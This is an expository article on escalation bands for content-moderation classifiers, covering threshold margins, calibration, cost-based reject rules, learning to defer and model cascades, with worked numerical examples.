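# Distance from the decision threshold as a confidence signal for escalation

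## Scores, thresholds and margins

Automated screening systems decide which items to allow in large volumes of text, images or network traffic. A classifier gives each item a risk score, which is higher for items more likely to be harmful, and the system blocks or flags the item if its score passes a decision threshold. Many systems treat items that score close to the threshold as doubtful and pass them to a human reviewer or to a more capable classifier that needs more computation. This step is called escalation, or deferral in much of the research literature. The distance between the score and the threshold serves as a confidence signal, and it takes little extra computation because the classifier has already produced the score.

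The idea that a classifier should hand over its doubtful cases, known as a "reject option", was already sixty years old according to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Whether the cases closest to a threshold are the right ones to hand over depends a good deal on what kind of number the score is.

### One classifier and four posts

Suppose a forum uses a classifier to give each post a risk score between 0 and 1, and blocks any post that scores 0.20 or more. The threshold is low because the operators consider missing a harmful post worse than blocking a harmless one. Four posts arrive, with scores of 0.05, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.95.

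The margin of a post is its risk score minus the decision threshold. Its sign shows which side of the threshold the post is on, and its size shows how far away the post is. If the forum escalates every post within 0.10 of the threshold, its escalation band runs from 0.10 to 0.30, and the four posts fall into three zones. The last two columns below assume that the score is the true probability of harm.

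| Risk score | Margin | Zone | Probability of the likelier class | Chance that the threshold decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.15 | allow | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.18 | −0.02 | escalate | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | +0.20 | block | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | +0.75 | block | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A moderator reviews only the post that scored 0.18. If the system got one of the other three wrong, it made a confident error, which is a wrong decision that nobody reviews because its score lies outside the escalation band.

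### Risk score, class probability and distance

"Confidence" often means the probability of the predicted class, shown in the fourth column of the table. For a risk score p, this is max(p, 1 − p). It is easy to confuse with the risk score itself, but a post with a risk score of 0.05 has a class probability of 0.95. It is just as easy to confuse with distance from the threshold.

In the example, the post at 0.40 has the lowest class probability, 0.60, but the post at 0.18 is the nearest to the threshold. A moderator with time to review only one post would pick a different one depending on which signal they used. The two signals always rank posts in the same order only when the threshold is 0.5, because max(p, 1 − p) equals 0.5 + |p − 0.5|, which is the distance from 0.5 plus a constant. With a threshold of 0.20, as the score rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the distance from the threshold grows but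 the class probability falls.

In the last column of the table, the forum blocks the post scored 0.40 although it is probably harmless. Any threshold below 0.5 creates a range of scores where this happens, and the operators accept it in order to miss fewer harmful posts. But it limits how useful distance is as a confidence signal. About one in five posts allowed just below the threshold is harmful, while about four in five posts blocked just above it are harmless. A moderator who counted both kinds of mistake equally would find them more often among posts scored 0.40 than among posts scored 0.18, even though the latter are ten times closer to the threshold. Within each side, errors do become more frequent as the score nears the threshold.

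Published work often measures distance from 0.5 and calls it a margin. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of Google guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. To choose examples for human labelling, its developers computed |probability − 0.5| as the "margin score" and took the examples with the lowest scores, plus 10% of the high-margin examples in case some confident predictions were wrong. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) used 1 − |2p − 1| as one of their uncertainty signals, which is highest at p = 0.5.

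Thresholds in use are often not 0.5. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) presented a guard platform that lets administrators choose the threshold, and gave 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as typical settings. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used 0.6 for Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, and then ran it again at the threshold that flagged the same share of comments as the reference labels did.

A system can also use both signals at once. *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) presents a prompt filter for Bangla with three classes: unsafe, safe, and safe but sensitive. The filter refuses a prompt when the unsafe probability is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it marks the prompt for review when one minus the largest class probability is at least 0.45. The review rule measures uncertainty about the label, which is reasonable but differs from uncertainty about whether to refuse. A prompt at 0.42 unsafe and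 0.58 safe is only 0.01 below the refusal threshold, but it passes without review because its uncertainty is 0.42. A prompt at 0.10 unsafe, 0.50 safe and 0.40 safe but sensitive goes to review because its uncertainty is 0.50, although both likely labels are harmless.

### Where the score comes from

A linear classifier is the simplest source of a score. It multiplies each feature by a weight, then sums the results and adds a constant to get f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of f(x) determines the decision, and the points where f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. If y is the true label, +1 or −1, the functional margin is y·f(x). The geometric margin is y·f(x) divided by the length of the weight vector w, and its absolute value is the distance from the point to the boundary. For example, with w = (3, 4), b = −5 and a point at (3, 1) labeled +1, f(x) is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8. Since w has length 5, the point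 lies 1.6 from the boundary. Doubling w and b doubles the functional margin to 16 but doesn't change the boundary or the distance. The raw outputs of two linear classifiers are therefore not comparable until someone fixes the scale.

The sign of these textbook margins depends on the true label, and is positive when the classifier is right. The true label is unknown at the moment of escalation, so the system has only the side of the boundary and the distance from it. Because that distance is purely geometric, a point can lie far from the boundary either because it is a clear case or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that take the internal activations of the language model they monitor as input, are often linear classifiers of this kind.

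Most neural classifiers add a step. The network produces an unbounded number z, the logit, and a sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores but not the distances between them. A threshold of 0.20 corresponds to a logit of about −1.39, and on the logit scale the four posts lie 1.56, 0.13, 0.98 and 4.33 from it. The post at 0.05 is nearer to the threshold than the post at 0.40 in probability (0.15 against 0.20) but farther from it in logits (1.56 against 0.98). Which items are nearest the threshold can therefore depend on the scale. A band defined by its two end points selects the same items on either scale, because each end point has an exact counterpart, whereas a band defined as "within 0.10" of the threshold can select different items.

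Guard models get their scores from words. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained a language model at Meta to begin its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe". Each of these is a single token, the unit in which a language model writes, so the probability of the first token yields a score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out the usual calculation, which takes the logits of the label tokens and renormalises over those alone:

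p(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

The score is the sigmoid of the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits. Renormalising over these two words discards the probability the model gave to all others. If the model assigns 0.16 to "unsafe", 0.64 to "safe" and 0.20 to everything else, the score is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.20. If it assigns 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90, the score is again 0.20, even though the two answers together received only 0.10 of the probability. *ShieldGemma* applies the same method to the tokens "Yes" and "No". It adds a temperature that divides the log-likelihoods and a term that pulls the result towards 0.5, both adjustable, and changing either one changes every margin.

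The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Weng and colleagues asked seven general vision-language models the same safety question in 15 equivalent wordings. The standard deviation of a single input's score across the wordings averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the benchmark. That is enough to move an item from one side of a band like the forum's to the other. The models had no safety training for the task, and scores from purpose-built guard models may well vary less.

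Some risk scores are not meant as probabilities. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a moderator that scores content from 0 to 100, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. An item scored 41 is 1 point above the moderate threshold and 19 points below the loose one. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their study because the services' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

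Many classifiers also return one score per category of harm. Inan and colleagues reduced these to a single score by taking the highest. *PGuard* (2026) instead describes a guardrail that scores text token by token and keeps a separate threshold for each category, so an item has several margins. A post might score 0.30 for violence against a threshold of 0.50 and 0.18 for self-harm against a threshold of 0.20. The violence score is higher, but the self-harm score is only 0.02 below its threshold, compared with 0.20 for violence.

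### Calibration

A score is calibrated when the stated probability matches the observed frequency, so about 70% of items scored 0.7 are harmful. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration similarly for the probability of the predicted class. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

No finite sample has enough items at exactly 0.8 to check this, so researchers group predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the items:

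ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The following example has 1,000 decisions in three bins.

| Mean confidence | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

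The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. Accuracy is lower than confidence in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident.

The standard ECE can miss errors in risk scores that matter for escalation near a threshold. It bins items by the probability of the predicted class, so risk scores of 0.20 and 0.80 fall in the same bin, with a confidence of 0.80. Suppose a classifier gives equal numbers of items each score, and the true rates of harm are 0.30 and 0.90. The predictions are right 70% of the time at 0.20 and 90% of the time at 0.80. Their average accuracy of 80% matches the confidence, so the ECE is zero even though every risk score is too low by 0.10. Weng and colleagues avoid this by binning the risk score itself and comparing it with the observed share of unsafe items, a version they call binary ECE. Binary ECE still averages over the whole range of scores, so if 2%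 of items lie near the threshold and their scores are off by 0.30, they add only 0.006 to the total.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful, either. A classifier that gave every item the same score, equal to the overall rate of harm, would have an ECE of zero. Weng and colleagues tested nearly this case as a reference, using a constant score of 0.403, the unsafe share in their training data. The unsafe share in the test data was 0.381, so the constant score's ECE works out at about 0.02. The average of the 15 wordings had a higher ECE, 0.109, even though it carried information about which items were unsafe.

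### Error ranking and the risk–coverage curve

The constant score lacks error ranking, the ability to place wrong decisions below right ones. This property is more basic for deciding what to escalate. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that an ideal confidence function only has to rank predictions coherently, without producing true probabilities. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) makes the same point about abstaining on doubtful inputs and detecting misclassified ones, which researchers often treat as separate tasks although both depend on the ranking.

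Two quantities measure how well the ranking works. Coverage is the share of items the system decides automatically, and selective risk is the error rate among those items. In the three-bin example, the classifier makes 255 errors in 1,000 decisions, so the selective risk at full coverage is 25.5%. Escalating the least confident bin leaves 800 decisions with 165 errors, a risk of 20.6%. Escalating the middle bin as well leaves 500 decisions with 75 errors, a risk of 15%. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv traced such curves for image classifiers, using the largest class probability as the signal. One network had an error rate of about 6.5% across all images. In one run, it kept 78.6% of the test images and had an error rate of 0.9% on those.

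Relabeling the three bins with confidences of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85 reduces the ECE from 0.09 to zero. The risk–coverage curve does not change, because the items stay in the same order. The top bin still contains 75 errors, which a team that reviews only the two lower bins will miss.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over the range of coverage, and lower is better. If items within each bin come in random order, the example has an AURC of about 0.18. Escalating items at random would give a flat curve at the overall error rate, with an AURC of 0.255, and a perfect ranking of the same decisions would give about 0.04. Part of any AURC thus reflects the classifier's accuracy. Researchers have tried to remove that part by subtracting the score of the perfect ranking, but *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024)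 cites several works in which the corrected figure still depended on overall accuracy. AURC is safe enough for comparing two confidence signals on the same classifier's decisions, but it can mislead when used to compare classifiers.

### Bands and one-sided escalation

The first classifier allows items that score below the escalation band and blocks items that score above it, without escalating either. It can therefore make confident errors at both ends, by allowing harmful items with very low scores and blocking harmless items with very high ones.

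One-sided escalation sends every item above a low threshold to the second stage, with no upper limit beyond which the first classifier decides alone. If the forum escalated everything above 0.10, a reviewer would see the posts at 0.18, 0.40 and 0.95. PGuard supports an arrangement of this type, in which a fast model scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model. This is a cascade, a sequence of classifiers in which one that needs little compute decides some items and passes the rest to one that needs more. Harmless items with high scores now get a second look, and the remaining confident errors are harmful items that score below the low threshold. However, the second stage has more items to process because it also receives the obvious cases. This design does not use distance from the threshold. It escalates an item at 0.95 because the item looks harmful, not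 because its label is in doubt, so evidence that one-sided cascades work is not evidence that distance is a good confidence signal.

Whether the distance is a good signal depends on whether the classifier's scores are calibrated and whether its errors gather near the threshold. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) compared ten language models used as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks and found that measures of calibration and error ranking often disagree. Fitting a single rescaling constant per model cut the calibration error of the six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing how each model's decisions ranked by confidence.

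Even perfect calibration would not answer the second question. It guarantees that the error rate rises towards the threshold on each side, but the number of errors also depends on how many items have each score. If the forum receives 1,000 posts scored around 0.18 and 50,000 scored around 0.01, calibrated scores imply about 180 harmful posts in the first group and about 500 in the second, which is far outside the band.

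## What decision theory says about escalating near the threshold

The forum allows 500 harmful posts at scores around 0.01, but finding them would mean reviewing 50,000 posts, so missing them is not necessarily a fault in its escalation band. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed post and a wrongly blocked post each do, and how much effort a review takes. Decision theory weighs these factors for each post. If the scores are calibrated and the reviewer is reliable, the posts worth escalating form a band around the threshold that usually extends further on one side than the other.

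### Chow's reject option

The theory began with machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) used statistical decision theory to design a machine that reads worn or noisy print and can either name a character or reject it. He gave a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate, which suits an operator with a fixed number of reviewers.

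Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and described a simpler case, in which all errors cost the same, a rejection costs less than an error, and correct recognition costs nothing. With two classes, an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of c, the rule is to reject an item when p, the probability of one of the classes, lies between c and 1 − c. Choosing the likelier class is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so rejection has the lower expected cost when that probability exceeds c. If c is 0.2, the system decides alone when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, it has no reason to reject anything, because choosing the likelier class has an expected cost of at most 0.5.

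In 1970 Chow worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that on a plot of the error rate against the rejection rate, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold there. In the two-class case that threshold is c, because items at the edge of the band are wrong with probability c. Rejecting another 1,000 items therefore removes about 200 errors when c is 0.2, but only about 20 when c is 0.02.

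### The band when the two errors differ in cost

A screening system seldom has equal costs. Let p be the calibrated probability that a post is harmful, M the cost of a miss (allowing a harmful post), F the cost of a false alarm (blocking a harmless one) and r the cost of a review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are:

- allow: pM
- block: (1 − p)F
- review: r

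Let p be the probability that a post violates the rules, F the loss from blocking an acceptable post, M the loss from allowing a violating one, and r the loss from review. Without review, blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing when (1 − p)F < pM, so the decision threshold is F/(F + M). Review has a lower expected loss than allowing when r < pM, or p > r/M, and a lower expected loss than blocking when r < (1 − p)F, or p < 1 − r/F. The best policy is therefore to allow posts with p below r/M, block posts with p above 1 − r/F, and escalate the posts in between.

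This band exists only if r/M is less than 1 − r/F, which rearranges to r < FM/(F + M). The right-hand side is the expected loss from deciding a post exactly at the threshold, where allowing and blocking have the same expected loss. If r is greater than this, no post is worth reviewing.

Suppose that in the forum a miss costs 20, a false alarm 5 and a review 1. The threshold is 5/25 = 0.20, as before. Review can be worthwhile as long as it costs less than 100/25 = 4, and at a cost of 1 the band runs from 0.05 to 0.80.

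The band extends 0.15 below the threshold and 0.60 above it. In general, the two widths are:

below: (1/M) × (FM/(F + M) − r)

above: (1/F) × (FM/(F + M) − r)

The widths below and above therefore stand in the ratio F to M, here 1 to 4. The wider side is the one where the forum blocks, even though misses cost more than false alarms, because the possible mistake above the threshold is a false alarm. Each 0.01 the score rises above the threshold reduces the expected cost of blocking by only 0.05, while each 0.01 it falls below the threshold reduces the expected cost of allowing by 0.20. The score therefore has to move four times as far upwards as downwards before a review is no longer worth its cost.

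A symmetric band is optimal only when M and F are equal. The forum's original band, from 0.10 to 0.30, leaves every post between 0.30 and 0.80 blocked without review. Widening the band equally on both sides until it reaches 0.80 would cover those posts, but would also send every post below 0.05 to a moderator. A post scored 0.01 has an expected cost of 0.20 if allowed and a cost of 1 if reviewed. For the 50,000 posts in the earlier example, the expected cost of the misses is 500 × 20 = 10,000, while reviewing all the posts would cost 50,000. The forum should allow these posts without review unless a miss costs more than 100.

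Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analysed the equal-cost case with calibrated scores and a perfect reviewer. In that case, the value of reviewing an item is min(p, 1 − p), which peaks at 0.5. A team with a fixed review budget should therefore review the items closest to 0.5, whatever the distribution of scores. They did not analyse weighted costs, but pointed out that a different objective can also break the symmetry around 0.5. F1, for example, is a common accuracy measure that combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier with a best F1 of 0.60 has its threshold at 0.30, and the most valuable reviews need not lie symmetrically around that threshold.

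By the same formulas, one-sided escalation makes sense when review costs much less than a false alarm, because the upper edge, 1 − r/F, is then close to 1. If the forum's second stage were a model costing 0.01 per post instead of a moderator costing 1, the band would run from 0.0005 to 0.998. Almost every post the first classifier blocks would go to the second stage, and a blocked post's distance from the threshold would hardly matter.

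### What the margin measures

The margin has an exact meaning in terms of cost. Subtracting the expected cost of blocking from that of allowing gives:

pM − (1 − p)F = (F + M) × (p − F/(F + M)) = (F + M) × margin

For the forum, each 0.01 of margin is worth 0.25. The size of the margin therefore shows how much the forum would lose, on average, by choosing the worse of its two automatic actions. The gain from review is a different quantity, because a review replaces the better of the two actions:

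gain = min(pM, (1 − p)F) − r

| Risk score | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of blocking | Margin | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.75 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.18 | 3.60 | 4.10 | −0.02 | 2.60 |
| 0.40 | 8.00 | 3.00 | +0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.95 | 19.00 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

The post at 0.05 is closer to the threshold than the post at 0.40, but reviewing it gains nothing, while reviewing the post at 0.40 gains 2. A queue sorted by distance would put these two posts in the wrong order.

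A queue sorted by class probability has a different fault. It would put the post at 0.40 ahead of the post at 0.18, although reviewing the latter gains more. The block at 0.40 is probably wrong, but it is still the better automatic action because blocking has an expected cost of 3 and allowing has an expected cost of 8. The decisions most likely to be wrong are also the ones most worth reviewing only when all errors cost the same.

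Within each side of the threshold, distance ranks posts correctly. The gain from escalating is greatest at the threshold, where it equals FM/(F + M) − r, or 3 for the forum. It falls by M for each unit of distance below the threshold and by F for each unit above. A team that knows F and M can make distances comparable across the two sides by multiplying them by M (20 for the forum) for posts it would allow and by F (5) for posts it would block. The post at 0.05 then has a weighted distance of 3 and the post at 0.40 a weighted distance of 1, which correctly puts the post at 0.40 first for escalation.

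### The scale of the score

These results hold for distances in probability, because expected cost is linear in p. On the logit scale, the margin is the logarithm of a ratio of costs:

ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(F/M) = ln(pM / ((1 − p)F))

The order of these two posts reverses in logits because the two costs differ by a factor of 8/3 for the post at 0.40 and 4.75 for the post at 0.05. The logit order matches the order by gain from review for this pair, but that is no reason to prefer logits in general. The optimal band extends 1.56 logits below the threshold and 2.77 above it, so a symmetric band is still wrong in logits, though less wrong than in probability.

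An activation probe's raw output must be fitted to observed frequencies before it can be interpreted in terms of costs, as a logit can. Until then, we can't use the formulas r/M and 1 − r/F to set the edges of the probe's escalation band.

### How accurate the probabilities must be

Chow's rule uses very little of the information in a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since any item above 0.80 gets the same label. This weakens the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that the rule is optimal only with exact class probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

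The forum's decision depends on whether p is below 0.05, between 0.05 and 0.80, or above 0.80. The threshold of 0.20 has no effect as long as a moderator reviews every post in the band. Calibration near the threshold affects only which escalated posts get reviewed first and what happens to them if no moderator is free. Calibration near the edges affects which posts are escalated. Suppose the classifier is overconfident and 80% of the posts it scores at 0.90 are harmful. The upper edge should then be at a score of 0.90, and an operator who places it at 0.80 will block some posts that deserved a review. Small errors in placing an edge do little harm because the gain from review is zero there. Larger errors are harder to rule out at the lower edge, where harmful posts are rare. If 5 of 100 labeled posts near that edge are harmful, the standard error of that 5% is about two percentage points.

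*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate reject threshold for each class. Two reject thresholds can also be chosen using the ROC curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. Methods based on this curve pick the two points on it, and hence the two thresholds, that minimise the total cost. They require labeled examples and known costs. The score doesn't have to be a probability, but it must rank posts in roughly the right order, because no pair of cut-offs can single out a harmful post that scores below thousands of harmless ones.

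### Reviewers who make mistakes

A real reviewer also makes errors. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of Chow's rule for this case, under which the classifier defers when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert.

If the reviewer's mistakes cost the same on average for every post, they simply add to the price of a review. An average of 0.5 raises the forum's price from 1 to 1.5 and narrows the band to between 0.075 and 0.70. But a reviewer's mistakes usually depend on what the posts are. Suppose the moderator misses 10% of harmful posts and wrongly blocks 10% of harmless ones. The expected cost of a review becomes:

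r + 0.1 × pM + 0.1 × (1 − p)F

The band then runs from about 0.08 to 0.54. The upper edge moves much farther than the lower one because the moderator now lets through some harmful posts that the classifier would have blocked. At a score of 0.60, an automatic block has an expected cost of 2, while a review has an expected cost of 2.4 (1 for the review itself and 1.4 for the moderator's likely mistakes).

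Two posts with the same score can need different treatment when the moderator is better at reviewing some kinds of post than others. Suppose two posts both score 0.40, and so have the same margin of 0.20. The moderator can read the first without error, but the second is in a language the moderator reads poorly, which leads to a 40% error rate for harmful and harmless posts alike. Blocking either post has an expected cost of 3. Reviewing the first has an expected cost of 1, so the forum should escalate it. Reviewing the second has an expected cost of 5.4, so the forum should not.

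### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls the general solution "learning to defer". The classifier and its deferral rule learn from the errors of the whole system, including those of whoever handles the deferred cases. One example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. Sending these cases to a doctor who is even worse at them would make the system less accurate, so the model should classify them itself despite its uncertainty.

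They also proved that learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection when the reviewer has the same loss on every example, as a perfect reviewer does. For other reviewers, they described two designs. The first fits a lower and an upper threshold to an existing classifier's score, so the band can be asymmetric, but deferral still depends only on the score. The second also uses the input to decide whether to defer, so it can treat the two posts at 0.40 differently.

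Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad and asking the expert carries no penalty, the classifier should defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right. The classifier should therefore keep an item with a class probability of 0.60 if the expert is right about such items only 55% of the time, but defer an item at 0.90 if the expert is right 95% of the time. A constant penalty for each query adds one term to the comparison.

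Mozannar and Sontag showed that an obvious way to apply this rule can fail when the classifier has limited capacity. That approach trains a classifier and a separate model that predicts whether the expert will be right, then defers to whichever is more confident. In their example, the expert classifies one of two groups of items perfectly. A linear classifier trained on both groups can end up unable to separate the classes in either, when it would do better to ignore the expert's group and learn only the other. Their own method trains a single model with an extra output for deferral. In 200 simulations of such two-group problems, it was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate than the separate models (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06).

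The advantage was smaller on real data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it averaged about one percentage point over a range of simulated experts. The gap was larger with only 2,000 training images, where the joint method reached 70.12% accuracy and the separate models 62.33%. Mozannar and Sontag also used 24,783 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Their simulated reviewer gave the correct label with probability 0.75 for tweets in African-American English and 0.90 for other tweets, and otherwise guessed. The joint method reached 92.91% accuracy and the separate models 92.42%. A reference system given the reviewer's error rates reached 93.22%, so a better deferral rule could have added little.

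However, even with a simulated reviewer who was equally reliable on both groups of tweets, the separate models produced a gap of 0.449 between the groups' false-positive rates, roughly double the gap of 0.226 for the classifier alone. All of these reviewers were simulated with simple error rates, so the results test the deferral rules but don't show how human moderators perform on escalated posts.

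### When confidence is enough in a cascade

A cascade has the same structure, with a stronger model in place of the human. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) asked when the first model's confidence alone is a good guide to deferral. They counted all errors equally and measured confidence by the probability of the predicted class, which for two classes ranks items in the same order as distance from a threshold of 0.5. Their optimal rule is to defer when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of calling the second model.

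Escalating by confidence gives the same trade-off between accuracy and deferral as this rule if confidence ranks items in the same order as the second model's advantage does. The invented figures below cover two second models, and the orders match for only one of them.

| Item | First model is right | Generalist is right | Advantage | Specialist is right | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
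| B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

With the generalist, the item with the lowest confidence also gains the most from escalation, so escalating by confidence works. This can hold even if the generalist's accuracy varies between items, although constant accuracy is the simplest way to ensure it. With the specialist, the same rule escalates item A first and makes the system worse.

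Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with ImageNet photographs. The first model was trained on all the classes, and the second, a larger model, was trained on every dog image and a varying share of the other images. When the second model had seen all the images, taking its confidence into account added little. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, deferral based on the first model's confidence sent it non-dog images that it handled badly, and a rule that compared both models' confidence did clearly better. That rule needs the second model's output for every image, which defeats the purpose of a cascade, but its better results show how much useful information the first model's confidence leaves out.

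Noisy labels caused a different failure. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs. The first model had low confidence on these images and passed them to the second model, which did equally badly. Low confidence can mean that an item is hard for this model, or that nobody could label it reliably from the information available. A stronger model helps only in the first case, and the two cases can't be distinguished by the score alone.

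Distribution shift also weakened the rule. In another CIFAR-100 test, some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had only 50, while the test set had the same number of images for every class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the first model's confidence did not fully reflect this advantage, and the confidence rule fell behind as the imbalance grew.

To avoid running the second model on every input, Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the first model's class probabilities whether the second would do better. These "post-hoc" rules, which leave both classifiers unchanged, beat confidence in all three settings. They helped little when the second model was reliable on all kinds of input or when its errors were hard to predict. In one dog experiment that included 8% of the other images, a post-hoc rule overfitted its training data.

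When a screening system has only two classes, the first model's class probabilities amount to a single number, p. A post-hoc rule that uses only p can move the edges of the band or split it into pieces, but it can't distinguish two posts with the same score. To learn that the second model is weak in a certain language, the rule needs the language, or something correlated with it, as an input. Classifiers that return a score for each category of harm give the rule more information.

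Soen and colleagues learned the rule in a different way. For each of the two models, they define an "ideal distribution", which reweights the data towards inputs on which that model has low loss without straying too far from the original data. The rule defers an input to the expert when it is much more typical of the expert's ideal distribution than of the classifier's. One version of the method recovers Chow's rule with an imperfect expert. Another gives more weight to labels on which the expert does well, so it tends to defer items whose ambiguity the expert can resolve. In their experiments, the method was competitive with existing post-hoc rules and performed more consistently when they corrupted the data in different ways. An operator can change the share of items deferred by moving a threshold, without retraining the rule.

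## Choosing the width of the escalation band

The cost-based band edges, r/M and 1 − r/F, require the operator to assign costs to a missed harmful post, a wrongly blocked harmless one and a review. Operators often know only the cost of a review. Geifman and El-Yaniv preferred to work without costs for this reason, and gave the example of trying to assign a cost to an autopilot's decision to hand control back to the driver. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), an operator can instead fix the share of items that the system decides automatically and minimise the error rate among them, as Chow did, or fix the error rate and maximise the share.

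### Review capacity and the density of scores

The escalation rate is the share of items whose scores fall inside the band. If a platform screens one million items a day and 2% of them score inside the band, its reviewers receive 20,000 items. At one minute per item, they need about 333 hours a day, which requires 48 reviewers working seven hours each.

This workload depends on where the band sits as well as how wide it is, because scores are spread unevenly. Most traffic on most platforms is harmless, so scores tend to cluster near zero. Suppose the platform's band runs from 0.10 to 0.30, 3% of items score between 0.05 and 0.10, and 0.5% score between 0.30 and 0.80. Lowering the bottom edge by 0.05 would add 30,000 reviews a day, while raising the top edge by 0.50 would add only 5,000.

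The density of scores near the threshold can also change from day to day. If a news event raises the share of items in the band from 2% to 3%, the workload rises to 500 hours even with the same settings. An operator can avoid this by fixing the number of reviews and letting the edges of the band move, so that moderators always see the 20,000 items that would benefit most from review. The error rate then varies, and a post that would get a review on a quiet day may not get one on a busy day.

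### Where extra review stops paying

Muric and Minton treated choosing the band as an optimisation problem. For a budget of B reviews, the best policy is the pair of thresholds, one at each edge of the band, that maximises some measure of accuracy while leaving at most B items between them. Repeating this for every budget gives a curve of the best accuracy achievable with each.

The main formula measures accuracy by the expected number of true positives, which is a poor guide for choosing the upper threshold. A harmful item above the lower threshold counts as a true positive whether the reviewer or the classifier flags it, so the total does not depend on the upper threshold. The budget curves use F1 instead, which also penalises false positives.

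Muric and Minton tested 900 pairs of thresholds in simulation, with 100 runs of 10,000 items for each pair. They drew the scores from a mixture of two beta distributions, one concentrated near 0 and the other near 1. One version weighted the two equally, and two others weighted them 70 to 30 and 30 to 70. With equal weights and review limited to 20% of items, the best F1 was about 0.93. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, rose steeply with a little review and then levelled off. Recall, the share of harmful items that the system flags, rose more gradually.

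The benefit of review can be calculated from the same distributions. With equal weights, a threshold of 0.5 and no review, about 12% of decisions are wrong and F1 is about 0.88. Reviewing the 20% of items nearest 0.5 removes about 40% of the errors. Reviewing another 20% removes a further 25% of the original errors and brings F1 to about 0.96. The benefit of each additional review falls smoothly, so the curve has no clear point where review stops being worthwhile. At a budget of 20%, preventing one more error takes about six more reviews, and at 40% it takes about eight. Whether preventing an error justifies eight reviews again depends on the harm an error does relative to the effort of a review.

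The two lopsided mixtures gave different F1 values because F1 ignores correctly allowed items. Without review, F1 is about 0.91 when most items are positive and 0.82 when most are negative. Muric and Minton attributed the difference to lower confidence when most scores are near 0, but the two mixtures are mirror images, so their scores lie equally far from 0.5, and about 12% of unreviewed decisions are wrong in both. Content moderation usually resembles the mostly negative mixture, so its F1 can look poor even when its error rate is the same.

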